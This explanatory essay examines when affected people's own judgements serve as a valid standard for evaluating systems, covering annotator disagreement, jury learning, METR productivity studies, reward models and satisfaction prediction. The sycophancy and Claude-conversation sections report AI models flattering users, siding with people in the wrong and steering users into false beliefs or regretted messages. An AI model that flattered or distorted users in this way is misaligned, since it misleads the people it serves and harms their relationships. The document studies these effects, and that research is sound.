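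Other tasks had different ceilings. A system that always gave the majority answer would match 62.6% of individual judgements about the credibility of articles. It would match 99.7% of judgements about which meaning of a word a sentence used, so taking a majority vote loses little on that task.

The correction for carelessness is only partial. In 2,662 cases, an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times, so the researchers could see which answer that person gave most often. The correction moved the estimated accuracy about 27% of the way towards the figure based on those answers. It also assumes that each person has one right answer in mind, when some might accept either label. The annotators were paid to read the comments, so their opinions may differ from those of the people the comments were about.

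### Choosing a jury

When people disagree about a comment, a website still has to decide whether to remove it. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets whoever runs the system decide whose opinions should count.

"Jury Learning" starts with a dataset that records who gave each label, along with details such as their gender, race and political affiliation. The dataset has 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. A model trained on these ratings predicts how each person in the pool would rate a new comment, using the text, the groups the person belongs to, and their past ratings. A film service predicts what a subscriber will like in a similar way.

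The operator then describes a jury of, say, twelve people, half of them women and a third of them Black. The system picks people from the pool who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and takes the median result. It also reports how often the juries disagreed, and can find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the decision.

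Jury learning's predictions differed from a person's actual rating by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction per comment. The standard model was especially poor at predicting Black annotators' ratings, with an average error of 1.12 points. Jury learning reduced this to 0.65.

A version that used people's groups but not their individual histories had an average error of 0.81. Information about someone's race, gender and politics therefore helped much less than information about how that person had rated other comments. In the emotion study, too, annotators who shared an author's age group, gender and race were only slightly better at interpreting the author's posts. Replacing a few annotators with others from the same demographic group as the person concerned is a weak substitute for asking that person.

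The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design a jury, and analysed the choices of 16. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the mix of annotators behind the standard model, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Using these juries changed the decision on 14% of comments. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better, because no neutral set of labels exists to grade them against. The votes were also predicted by a model, rather than cast by jurors who had seen the comments.

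### Should the people most exposed to harm count for more?

Many of the moderators deliberately gave more seats to groups that the sample comments targeted. Gordon and colleagues defend this kind of choice partly because members of those groups may know things that other people don't. For example, a transgender reader may recognise a coded insult that most people would miss, and a majority vote would discard her label along with the careless ones.

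People exposed to harm also have more at stake. If a website leaves an insult up, the person it targets may stop using the site, while a reader who mistakenly thinks it harmless loses nothing. Counting both opinions equally lets outsiders outvote the people affected, as in Lagerspetz's example.

Extra weight is hard to assign fairly, however. Race and gender are only proxies for exposure, since one woman on a jury may have received threats for years and another none. Removing a comment also affects the person who wrote it, and a jury of only likely targets leaves that person out. Even within a targeted group, people disagree, so someone still has to decide how to combine their views.

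The more basic objection is that being exposed to harm doesn't settle questions of fact. A patient is the authority on how much her knee hurts, but that doesn't make her an authority on whether replacing the joint would stop the pain. Gordon and colleagues include misinformation and medical diagnosis among the tasks where people disagree about the right label. For diagnosis, they suggest giving more weight to doctors with particular training, a choice based on expertise rather than exposure to harm.

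Many cases involve both kinds of question, so an evaluator needs separate labels for each. Suppose a post accuses a butcher of selling spoiled meat. The butcher knows best how the accusation has harmed him, so his judgement should count for a lot in deciding whether the post is harassment. A food inspector should judge whether the meat was spoiled. Customers who fell ill were also harmed, but they can't tell from their symptoms alone whether the meat was the cause.

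## When are affected people's judgements a poor standard?

People's judgements are a poor standard for questions they can't settle from their own experience, such as what made them ill. Judgements can also mislead when the system being evaluated has influenced them, or when people are content only because they have learned to expect little.

### What people have authority over

The usual argument for treating people as the authority on their own satisfaction is that satisfaction consists in how people judge their situation, and that people know their own judgements better than anyone else does. If both premises are true, what people sincerely say is the ground truth for how satisfied they are.

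The first premise is close to a definition. A doctor who reads a contented patient's chart may discover that her care was bad, but not that she was unhappy with it. The premise is doubtful only if satisfaction means having what you want. A man might be pleased with his savings because he hasn't heard that his bank has failed. On that view he isn't satisfied, even if he says he is.

The second premise is about people's judgements, but evaluators only have reports of those judgements. People's knowledge of their own opinions doesn't help an evaluator if they have a reason to withhold them. In Niger, for example, villagers rarely disputed the aid lists at public meetings but often did so in later interviews.

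Even if both premises hold, they support only a conclusion about satisfaction. An evaluator who concludes from high ratings that a system works or is fair also assumes that satisfied people are usually right about such things.

Whether affected people's judgements are a poor standard depends on the question. A woman who has had a knee replaced knows whether it hurts less, but she could easily be wrong that the operation was the reason. People tend to have surgery when their pain is at its worst, and some of them would have improved without it.

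A patient's view of whether a hospital was fair to operate on her before others is hard to weigh. She knows how the staff treated her, but not how ill the other patients were, and she benefited from the decision. Philosophers also disagree about what makes such a decision fair. Some hold that a fair procedure is one that the people subject to it could accept, in which case her acceptance partly determines whether it was fair, while others hold that fairness means treating equally ill patients equally, in which case a hospital could be unfair even if every patient approved.

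Whether the operation was good for her in the long run is partly up to her, since she decides how much she cares about hiking compared with avoiding another operation. But a surgeon can better predict how long the joint will last.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

Even skilled people can misjudge their own work by a wide margin. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, examined whether AI tools sped up 16 software developers. The developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each task.

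The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. But tasks actually took 19% longer when the researchers allowed AI.

They made this mistake even though they had worked both with and without AI during the study. But no developer did the same task both ways, so nobody could see how long a particular task would otherwise have taken. The experiment could estimate the difference AI made only by comparing averages over many randomly assigned tasks.

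The measured slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and it is now out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) described a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and 47 new developers finished them 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that he expected to take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The developers' beliefs about AI therefore affected which tasks the experiment could measure, which makes it harder to check those beliefs.

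Self-reported speedups have meanwhile grown. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work instead of its speed, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard might not be important to the project.

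Even the estimates of value may be too high. Seven respondents reported a gain of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

The developers are still the best judges of how tired they are. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If AI makes the work less tiring, they have a good reason to like it. A company should ask its staff whether they enjoy a tool, but it needs a different measurement to find out how many more features the tool will help them finish by June.

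### Advice that people like because it agrees with them

A tool can also change the judgement that an evaluator plans to use. This is a particular risk with sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how flattering advice affects people in conflict with someone else.

They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

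The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum. They then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds of live chat.

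Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were for people who got the supportive advice.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
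| Imagined dispute, with advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The participants preferred the supportive advice. In the live chat, they rated its quality 9% higher and their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. Many described the flattering model as objective or fair.

In the live chat, nobody outside the conflict knew who had been at fault, so we can't say that any particular participant was wrong. But the researchers assigned people to the two models at random, so the two groups should have behaved about equally well in their conflicts. One group still ended up feeling about a point more in the right, because of the model they used rather than how they had behaved.

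The experiments can't show how much of the difference was due to flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint with the same title that they instructed one version of the live-chat model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. They didn't include a neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The harsh model may have made some people feel guiltier than they should have. The experiments also measured people's intentions after a single session, and some who meant to stay silent may have apologised the next day.

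Still, a company that graded advice by users' ratings would have chosen the supportive model. This concern also arises outside experiments, since OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for being too flattering. The ratings may accurately measure how much people liked the advice, but someone who asks about a quarrel with her sister presumably also wants to know if she was in the wrong.

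### What users approved of in real conversations

Ratings from everyday use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week in December 2025. The researchers, some of whom worked at Anthropic, used another Claude model to rate how far each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, on a scale from "none" to "severe".

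A conversation could distort someone's beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed that the government was plotting against him. It could distort his value judgements if he let Claude decide whether his girlfriend was a bad person, and his actions if he had Claude write a breakup message and sent it unchanged. In each case, the standard is meant to be the facts or the user's own values, not what Anthropic thinks he should value.

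The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

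These ratings don't show that users like distortion. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a man who got bad advice about his girlfriend might have given a thumbs-up for the sympathy. The data are observational, so they don't show how he would have rated a more careful answer, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Most importantly, a conversation can carry a risk of distortion without causing harm. If someone asks for help with a difficult message and Claude writes exactly what he wanted to say, his approval is justified.

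In the week of unrated conversations, the researchers found signs that the distortion had actually happened. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of cases and acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never go back and say so.

In one group of about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had written or coached them to write, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". In another group of about 50, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most kept their beliefs and expressed no regret.

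In the rated sample, conversations with signs that the user had adopted false beliefs got an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings, while those with signs that the user had acted against their own values got a much lower share. The lower share is partly a result of the method, because the researchers counted regret as one of the signs. The high ratings for conversations with signs of false beliefs are more worrying for an evaluator, because people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain.

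Companies also use human ratings to train preference models, which predict the choices or ratings people would give. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of these models, which its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would favour distorting ones. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite distorting answers, generated 32 responses to each, and checked which responses the model scored highest.

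Choosing the response that the preference model scored highest from increasingly large sets did not much change how common distorting answers were. The model therefore didn't favour these answers, as the users who gave ratings appeared to, but it also did little to reduce them and sometimes chose one when a better answer was available. The prompts were artificial and the model that classified the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

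### Being content with little

People's judgements of their situation can be a poor measure of how well off they are, even when no one has flattered or misinformed them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference. The fox's opinion of the grapes depends on whether it can get them, so its lack of interest is no evidence that it is better off without them.

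Elster distinguished this from deliberately coming to terms with a limit. A violinist who injures her hand might decide to teach instead, and work at enjoying it. The fox's preference changes without its noticing.

The economist Amartya Sen described what may be a real case of people's judgements adapting to deprivation in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one in forty widows did. Since widows were often among the most deprived people in Indian villages, Sen doubted they were so much healthier. He thought they had come to accept poor health as normal. They might instead have been reluctant to complain to an interviewer, in which case their answers were misleading but their judgements had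 not adapted.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gave another example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a village in Andhra Pradesh were malnourished and lacked a reliable supply of clean water, but they didn't consider their conditions unhealthy. They began to demand better services only after a government programme gave them information about how they could live.

None of this refutes the argument that people are the authority on their own satisfaction, since the women in Andhra Pradesh may have been as satisfied as they said. But an evaluator can go wrong by using satisfaction to work out who is doing well or who needs help.

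As a crude model, suppose that patients' satisfaction equals the care they get minus the care they expect, both on a scale from 0 to 10:

$$\text{satisfaction} = \text{care} - \text{expectation}.$$

Suppose a patient's satisfaction is the care she gets minus the care she expects. Anna gets 6 units and expects 8, so her satisfaction is −2. Beth gets 3 and expects 2, so hers is +1. A hospital that used satisfaction to decide who needed more nursing would move time from Beth to Anna, even though Beth already gets half as much care. If Beth's expectations dropped to zero, her satisfaction would rise to +3 with no improvement in her care. A proxy such as the hours a nurse spends with each patient would show that Beth gets less care.

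### The charge of paternalism

Overriding Beth's contentment for her own good is paternalistic, and it is easy to be wrong about other people's lives. For *The Disability Paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Just over half of those with serious and persistent disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent, though many outsiders would have expected otherwise. An evaluator who dismissed these answers as adaptation would be treating his own inability to imagine a good life with a disability as evidence that the answers were wrong.

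The theory of adaptive preferences makes this mistake tempting because it can fit any answer. A poor woman's complaint can be read as evidence that she is deprived, and her contentment as evidence that she has adapted. A claim that someone has adapted therefore needs other evidence, such as a medical examination or a change of mind when a new option appears.

The charge is weaker against measuring something than against acting on it. A hospital that records how many hours of nursing Beth gets, alongside her satisfaction, hasn't overridden her judgement. If it then offers her more hours, she can refuse. Nussbaum relies on a similar distinction when she argues that governments should make sure people can eat well, but not force them to. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting could choose to eat.

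But the offer costs money, and somebody else might have wanted it. When a programme has only a few places, giving one to a person who says she doesn't need it means refusing someone who says she does. The evaluator then has to decide whether to believe Beth.

### Would a better judgement from the same person help?

One way to avoid both blind trust and paternalism is to ask people again under better conditions. Evaluators could give them more information, let them live with the outcome for longer, or ask them several times.

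More information helped the women in Andhra Pradesh because they hadn't known that other people lived differently and that they could ask for the same. It may also have helped METR's own staff, who reported smaller gains from AI than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it. They may instead have overcorrected, or AI may be less useful in their jobs.

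Giving people information corrects their judgements only if it addresses the source of the error. In one of the flattery experiments, the researchers told some participants that their advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a person. People trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI system, but it influenced their verdicts on the dispute just as much. It would have been more relevant to tell them that the advice might be flattering them, but nobody did so before they gave their ratings. Whoever provides the information also has some control over the answer, since a campaign that tells women they are deprived could persuade them whether or not it is true.

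Waiting helps when people get feedback from events. A man who sends his girlfriend a message written by Claude sees how she reacts, and may realise that it didn't sound like him. The people who believed in conspiracies weren't corrected this way, because they could interpret almost anything as further proof. The developers gained experience with AI over many tasks but never saw the comparison that would have corrected them, and their estimate of the time saved moved only from 24% to 20%.

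Delay can even make a judgement less useful, because people may get used to an outcome as well as learn from it. A family that a programme wrongly refused might be angry in February and resigned by August, although it is no better off. An evaluator who asks only in August can't tell whether the family has learned from the refusal or just got used to it.

Asking people several times helps with this because it shows whether their answers change. If the family's satisfaction rises while its consumption stays the same, adaptation is a plausible explanation, but the family might also have learned that its neighbours needed the money more. In the flattery experiments, asking participants about their conflict before and after the chat could have shown which of the two models changed their minds more. Averaging several answers also reduces the effect of bad moods and careless mistakes.

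But repeating a survey doesn't correct an error that stays the same. If interviewers had asked Sen's widows about their health every month for a year, they might have heard the same answer each time. METR would like to survey its respondents again, partly to compare their forecasts with what they report later. The median respondent expected AI to multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027. If the median respondent then reports a value of 2.5, the forecast and the report will agree, but both could be overestimates.

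Some disagreements remain after all of these checks because the two sides are answering different questions. In Indonesia, for example, widows did not see themselves as especially poor, though their neighbours did. Suppose a widow knows how her neighbours live, and a year later she still puts herself on the fourth step of the ladder. Officials could accept her answer about how she lives now and still decide to help her because she would have nobody to turn to if she fell ill.

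## Do learned models of human preferences face the same gap?

Learned models of human preferences usually narrow the gap without closing it. An evaluator who distrusts a proxy such as spending or clicks can instead train a model on people's own choices, to predict something closer to what they care about. But the model's predictions contain errors, and the choices it learns from may differ from the judgements of the people affected.

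### An aid formula trained on villagers' rankings

The clearest example is *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance* (Follett and Henderson, 2022), which keeps the usual form of a proxy means test. It uses the weights that best reproduce villagers' rankings of their neighbours from poorest to richest, rather than the weights that best predict consumption.

The model gives household $i$, with traits $x_i$, a hidden score

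$$z_i = x_i\delta + \eta_i,$$

where $\delta$ is the list of weights and $\eta_i$ is random noise with a variance of 1. It assumes that villagers rank households in order of this score. The researchers see only the ranking, so they look for weights that make the observed rankings likely. If the weights put one household a full point above another, for example, the model gives villagers a 76% chance of ranking them in that order. The method starts from the assumption that most traits matter little, so that it doesn't read too much into the quirks of a few villages.

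Follett and Henderson tested this on rankings from the Indonesian experiment and from Burkina Faso, where each community had elected three people to rank its households for a discount on health insurance. They scaled the weights so that their average size was 1. In Burkina Faso, the formula trained on rankings gave a weight of 5.14 to having a household member with higher education, while the one trained on consumption gave it −0.22. For owning a bullock, the weights were 1.49 and −0.05. In both countries, villagers treated a good roof as a sign of wealth, but the consumption formula gave it a negative weight.

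Individual weights are easy to overinterpret. Once a formula includes a family's walls, assets and schooling, the roof may add little information, and its weight can turn negative by chance. Comparing which households the formulas select is more useful. The table shows error rates with the largest training samples, where the error rate is the share of households that should have been selected but that the formula missed.

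| Method | Reference | Burkina Faso | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Either | 80% | 70% |
| Formula trained on rankings | Villagers' rankings | 41% | 26% |
| Formula trained on consumption | Measured consumption | 57% | 30% |

Follett and Henderson say that their formula beats the proxy means test "on its own terms", because 41% and 26% are lower than 57% and 30%. But this comparison measures their formula against villagers' rankings and the proxy means test against consumption. It doesn't show that the new formula finds more households with low consumption, only that visible traits predict villagers' rankings better than they predict consumption, perhaps because villagers also look at roofs or because consumption surveys are noisy. The fairer comparison uses villagers' rankings as the reference for both formulas, and there the new one did better on average at every sample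 size.

Changing the target therefore solved part of the problem. It also saves villagers' time, because a government needs rankings from only a sample of communities. In Indonesia, the error rate stopped falling once the sample reached about 100 communities, or roughly 900 households.

The remaining errors have several possible causes. Neighbours who know that a man has just fallen ill can move his family down the ranking, but a formula can't unless somebody records the illness. The formula also applies the same weights everywhere, so it ranks households in a village outside the sample by what people in other villages consider poverty.

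No one has tested whether people would be more satisfied with these lists. Follett and Henderson suggest they might be, but they worked with existing data and paid nobody. In Indonesia, villagers seemed happier partly because the choice had come from a local process. Most villages would hold no meeting under the new formula, and their residents might see it as another formula from the capital.

Somebody also has to decide which parts of the villagers' judgement to keep. Follett and Henderson's correction for favouritism estimates the effect of connections to local leaders and leaves it out of the scores. In Indonesia the estimated effect was tiny (−0.04, with an interval from −0.46 to 0.34).

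When a community has several rankers, the model gives more weight to the less noisy ones. When the researchers shuffled one ranker's list at random, the model correctly gave it little weight. But a ranker can also look noisy because she knows about debts that the others don't.

### How a reward model learns from choices

Developers of chatbots use a similar method to score answers. Raters see a prompt and two answers and choose the one they prefer. A reward model, which is usually a language model adapted to produce a single number, learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, set out the standard training method, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula from 1952. If the model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

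$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

For each pair, the loss is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 69%. If the rater chose A, the loss is $-\ln 0.69$, or about 0.37. If she chose B, the loss is $-\ln 0.31$, or about 1.17, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

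Evaluators then test the model on pairs it hasn't seen. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose, with ties counting as half. In the example, the model is right if the rater chose A. Scores of 5 and −5 would count the same, because pairwise accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the difference.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the result. A reward model can therefore learn that one answer is better than another without learning whether either is good.

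Disagreement between raters causes a further problem. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, and let $d = r_A - r_B$. The average loss is

$$-0.6\ln\sigma(d) - 0.4\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, or $d = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. A perfectly trained model therefore puts A slightly ahead, and it can match at most 60% of individual choices on this pair.

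That slight lead could mean that nobody cares much either way, or that A contains a joke that 60% of people find mildly funny and 40% find deeply hurtful. The two cases produce identical training data, so the reward model will score A higher in both.

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) cites a more general result from Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023). When preferences depend on something the model can't observe, such as which group a rater belongs to, Bradley–Terry training ranks options as a Borda count would. A Borda count is a voting rule that gives an option a point for every alternative a voter ranks below it. The option ranked first can harm a minority.

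### From a person's judgement to a model's score

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get his deposit back. One answer is three lines long and tells him to write to his landlord by Friday, the deadline for claims. The other is a warm, well-organised page of general advice that leaves out the deadline. A month later, the tenant would have a considered judgement of which answer was better for him.

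The reward model learns from a rater's choice instead of that judgement. The rater compares the answers for a minute or two, hasn't seen the lease and has no deposit to lose. She may well choose the longer one. As with the annotators who guessed at other people's emotions, she can't use what the tenant knows but didn't write down. Even the tenant might have chosen the longer answer before he missed the deadline.

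The recorded label leaves out most of what the rater thought. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out that raters weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, while the data record only which answer won. The rater may have found both answers poor or hesitated for a long time, and the label would not show it. Another rater may apply different standards, such as preferring a firm refusal where the first would like a helpful alternative. Developers could keep some of this information by letting raters say how strongly they prefer an answer, and why.

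The model then has to predict the labels, and it often gets them wrong. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models on Anthropic's public dataset of human choices. Their ROC AUC stayed below 0.74 (guessing gives 0.5). With four added features (the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt), the best model reached 0.84.

A model that predicts the labels better doesn't necessarily agree with the tenant more often. If raters choose long answers because they look thorough, a model that takes length into account will match the raters more often but the tenant less often. Oprea and Bâra found that each feature had only a weak effect by itself, so this is a risk rather than something they observed.

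A model can also score an answer by its wording instead of its meaning. Razin and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with "implicit" ones, which score an answer by how much more likely a language model is to write it after training. The two kinds can use the same data, loss and underlying model, but the implicit ones relied more on particular words and usually did worse on paraphrased or translated answers. They did about as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code. A three-line answer that a tenant found useful could get a lower score after a rewrite that changed nothing he cares about.

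The bounds for yes-or-no labels apply to these losses too. Suppose, with invented figures, that raters choose the answer the tenant would have chosen in 85% of pairs, and that the reward model matches the raters in 75%. The model then matches tenants in between 60% and 90% of pairs. If the raters' errors and the model's errors are independent, the figure is 67.5%. More labels from the same raters could raise the 75%, but a model that predicted those raters perfectly would still match tenants only 85% of the time.

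### How much depends on knowing the user

Two people can ask the same question and need different answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can tell which answer suits a particular person. It used 2,830 questions from different users about art, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, the AI model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and one that deliberately left them out.

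Most existing reward models can't use information about the user, so in the main test they received only the question and the two answers. The best model chose the answer that met the user's criteria 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic, and the worst did little better than guessing. When Ma and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Flash each user's criteria, it was right 98% to 99% of the time.

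They attribute the gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences that a model can't infer from the question. Models can beat 50% without knowing anything about the user because some criteria, such as clear and practical advice, overlap with what most people want.

The size of the gap depends on how Ma and colleagues built the test. The same AI model wrote the answers from the criteria and then used those criteria to tell the answers apart, so a nearly perfect score is unsurprising. The score confirms that the pairs are consistent with the criteria. Five annotators, rather than the users, checked the answers, so the score doesn't show that users would have agreed with 98% of the labels.

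Annotators also rated the answers that met the criteria as more helpful in general, at 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5, compared with 4.30 to 4.55 for the others. A simple classifier given only how often each answer used words like "the" and "of" could pick the right one 61% to 65% of the time. But rewording every answer barely changed the accuracy of six reward models, so the models don't seem to have relied on surface style. Some of the 70% to 75% accuracy that good models achieve without a profile may come from picking the answer that was better for anyone.

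Existing reward models generally got worse when Ma and colleagues added the user's earlier questions to the prompt. They did better when a separate model first used those questions to predict what the user would want this time, and were often more accurate than with no information about the user. A person's history is itself a proxy for what they want now, since someone who has asked 10 questions about cheap travel may want to spend more on their honeymoon.

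### Does higher accuracy lead to better answers?

Developers use reward models to choose or improve a chatbot's answers, so they need to know whether a more accurate reward model will produce a better chatbot. Ma and colleagues say that earlier benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues, 2025), tested this only indirectly, for example with unrelated questions or a judge that had no criteria for the particular user.

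They ran a more direct test with six reward models from two families, Skywork and InternLM2. In one version, a small language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. In the other, they trained the small model to earn higher scores, using the PPO method. Another AI model then graded the answers against each user's criteria. The table shows averages over the three topics, and higher grades are better. Without any reward model, the average grade was 0.136.

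| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Grade, best of 16 | Grade after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model gave the best results, but the least accurate one came second. After PPO, two of the six small models were worse than before training.

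Six models are far too few to establish the strong link that Ma and colleagues describe between accuracy and results. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks. With six models, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlations also depend heavily on one model, since leaving out the smallest InternLM2 model would raise them to 0.7 and 0.9.

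The researchers defend their rankings by noting that they measured each model's accuracy on about 1,000 pairs per topic. This makes the accuracy figures precise, but it doesn't add models to the comparison. The grades also come from an AI judge. It agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, though those pairs were designed to be easy for someone who knows the criteria to tell apart. The judge may be less reliable on a small model's mediocre answers.

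The link is probably weak partly because pairwise accuracy is measured on a fixed set of answers. A developer who uses a reward model to pick one of 16 answers needs the top-scored answer to be good, and a model could rank most pairs correctly but still give a bad answer the highest score. For now, a developer choosing between two reward models with similar accuracy should try both and ask users to compare the resulting answers.

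### Predicting satisfaction from what people do

Few users rate what they are shown, but nearly all leave a record of clicks and pauses, so researchers have tried to predict satisfaction from behaviour. The quality of this work depends on whether anyone asks the users if the predictions are right.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, asked people how satisfied they were with AI overviews, the generated summaries that search engines show above their results. Their main dataset contains 6,589 searches by about 5,400 people on a commercial search engine. A pop-up asked these people to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

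Behaviour on a page with an AI overview is hard to interpret. In ordinary search, someone who opens a result and reads it for more than 30 seconds has probably found something useful. Below an AI overview, the same click might mean that the summary failed to answer the question or made the reader want to learn more. The researchers' system, STaRS, uses a language model to interpret each action in light of the question and the text, and then predicts a rating. The table compares its predictions with those of other methods on searches that the trained systems hadn't seen.

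| Method | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| Automated scores for whether the summary is faithful to its sources | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Automated scores for whether it answers the question | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| A language model that predicts satisfaction from the text alone | 0.34 to 0.37 |
| Standard machine-learning models that use behaviour and a quality score | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| STaRS | 0.46 |

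Behaviour improves the predictions, since removing it from an untrained version of STaRS lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.35. Still, a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, and the predictions were off by an average of 1.1 points on the five-point scale. People who answer pop-ups may also differ from those who close them.

The top row of the table shows that users' satisfaction had almost no relationship with whether the summary was faithful to its sources. The automated scores may be poor, but users are also badly placed to notice an invented fact in a summary because they don't know the answer. So even a perfect predictor of their satisfaction could give high scores to summaries that mislead them.

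Wang and colleagues suggest using predicted satisfaction as a reward for training the systems that write these summaries. Predicted and real satisfaction have a correlation of 0.46, so a change could easily raise the prediction while real satisfaction falls. A search company that tried this would need to keep showing the pop-up to a random sample of users and check the facts separately.

*MTRec* (2025) goes further in the same direction, describing a recommendation system that infers how satisfied people are from their behaviour, without asking them. The system assumes that users act to maximise their total satisfaction over time, and looks for the hidden rewards that would make their observed clicks and skips the best choices. If someone opens a story with a lurid headline and then avoids similar stories, the system can infer that she didn't enjoy the first one.

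This is more sophisticated than counting clicks, but it works only if users act to maximise their own satisfaction. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning and regrets it every time isn't doing that, yet the system would infer that she loves it. The main result from a live test on a short-video platform was a 7% increase in average viewing time over a week. Viewing time is the kind of behaviour the system was supposed to look beyond, and the increase could equally mean that users were happier or that they found it harder to stop.

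### An aid model tested on invented people

Nowak's AllotNet is a small model of how people think scarce aid should be shared, designed to avoid the averaging that happens when one reward model learns from many groups. It combines eight sets of weights over seven ethical criteria, in a mix that depends on the participant's background. Its training data are meant to come from Allot, a questionnaire in six languages with 27 dilemmas about whom to help first. The model outputs a queue of households for a person to review and isn't allowed to reject anyone.

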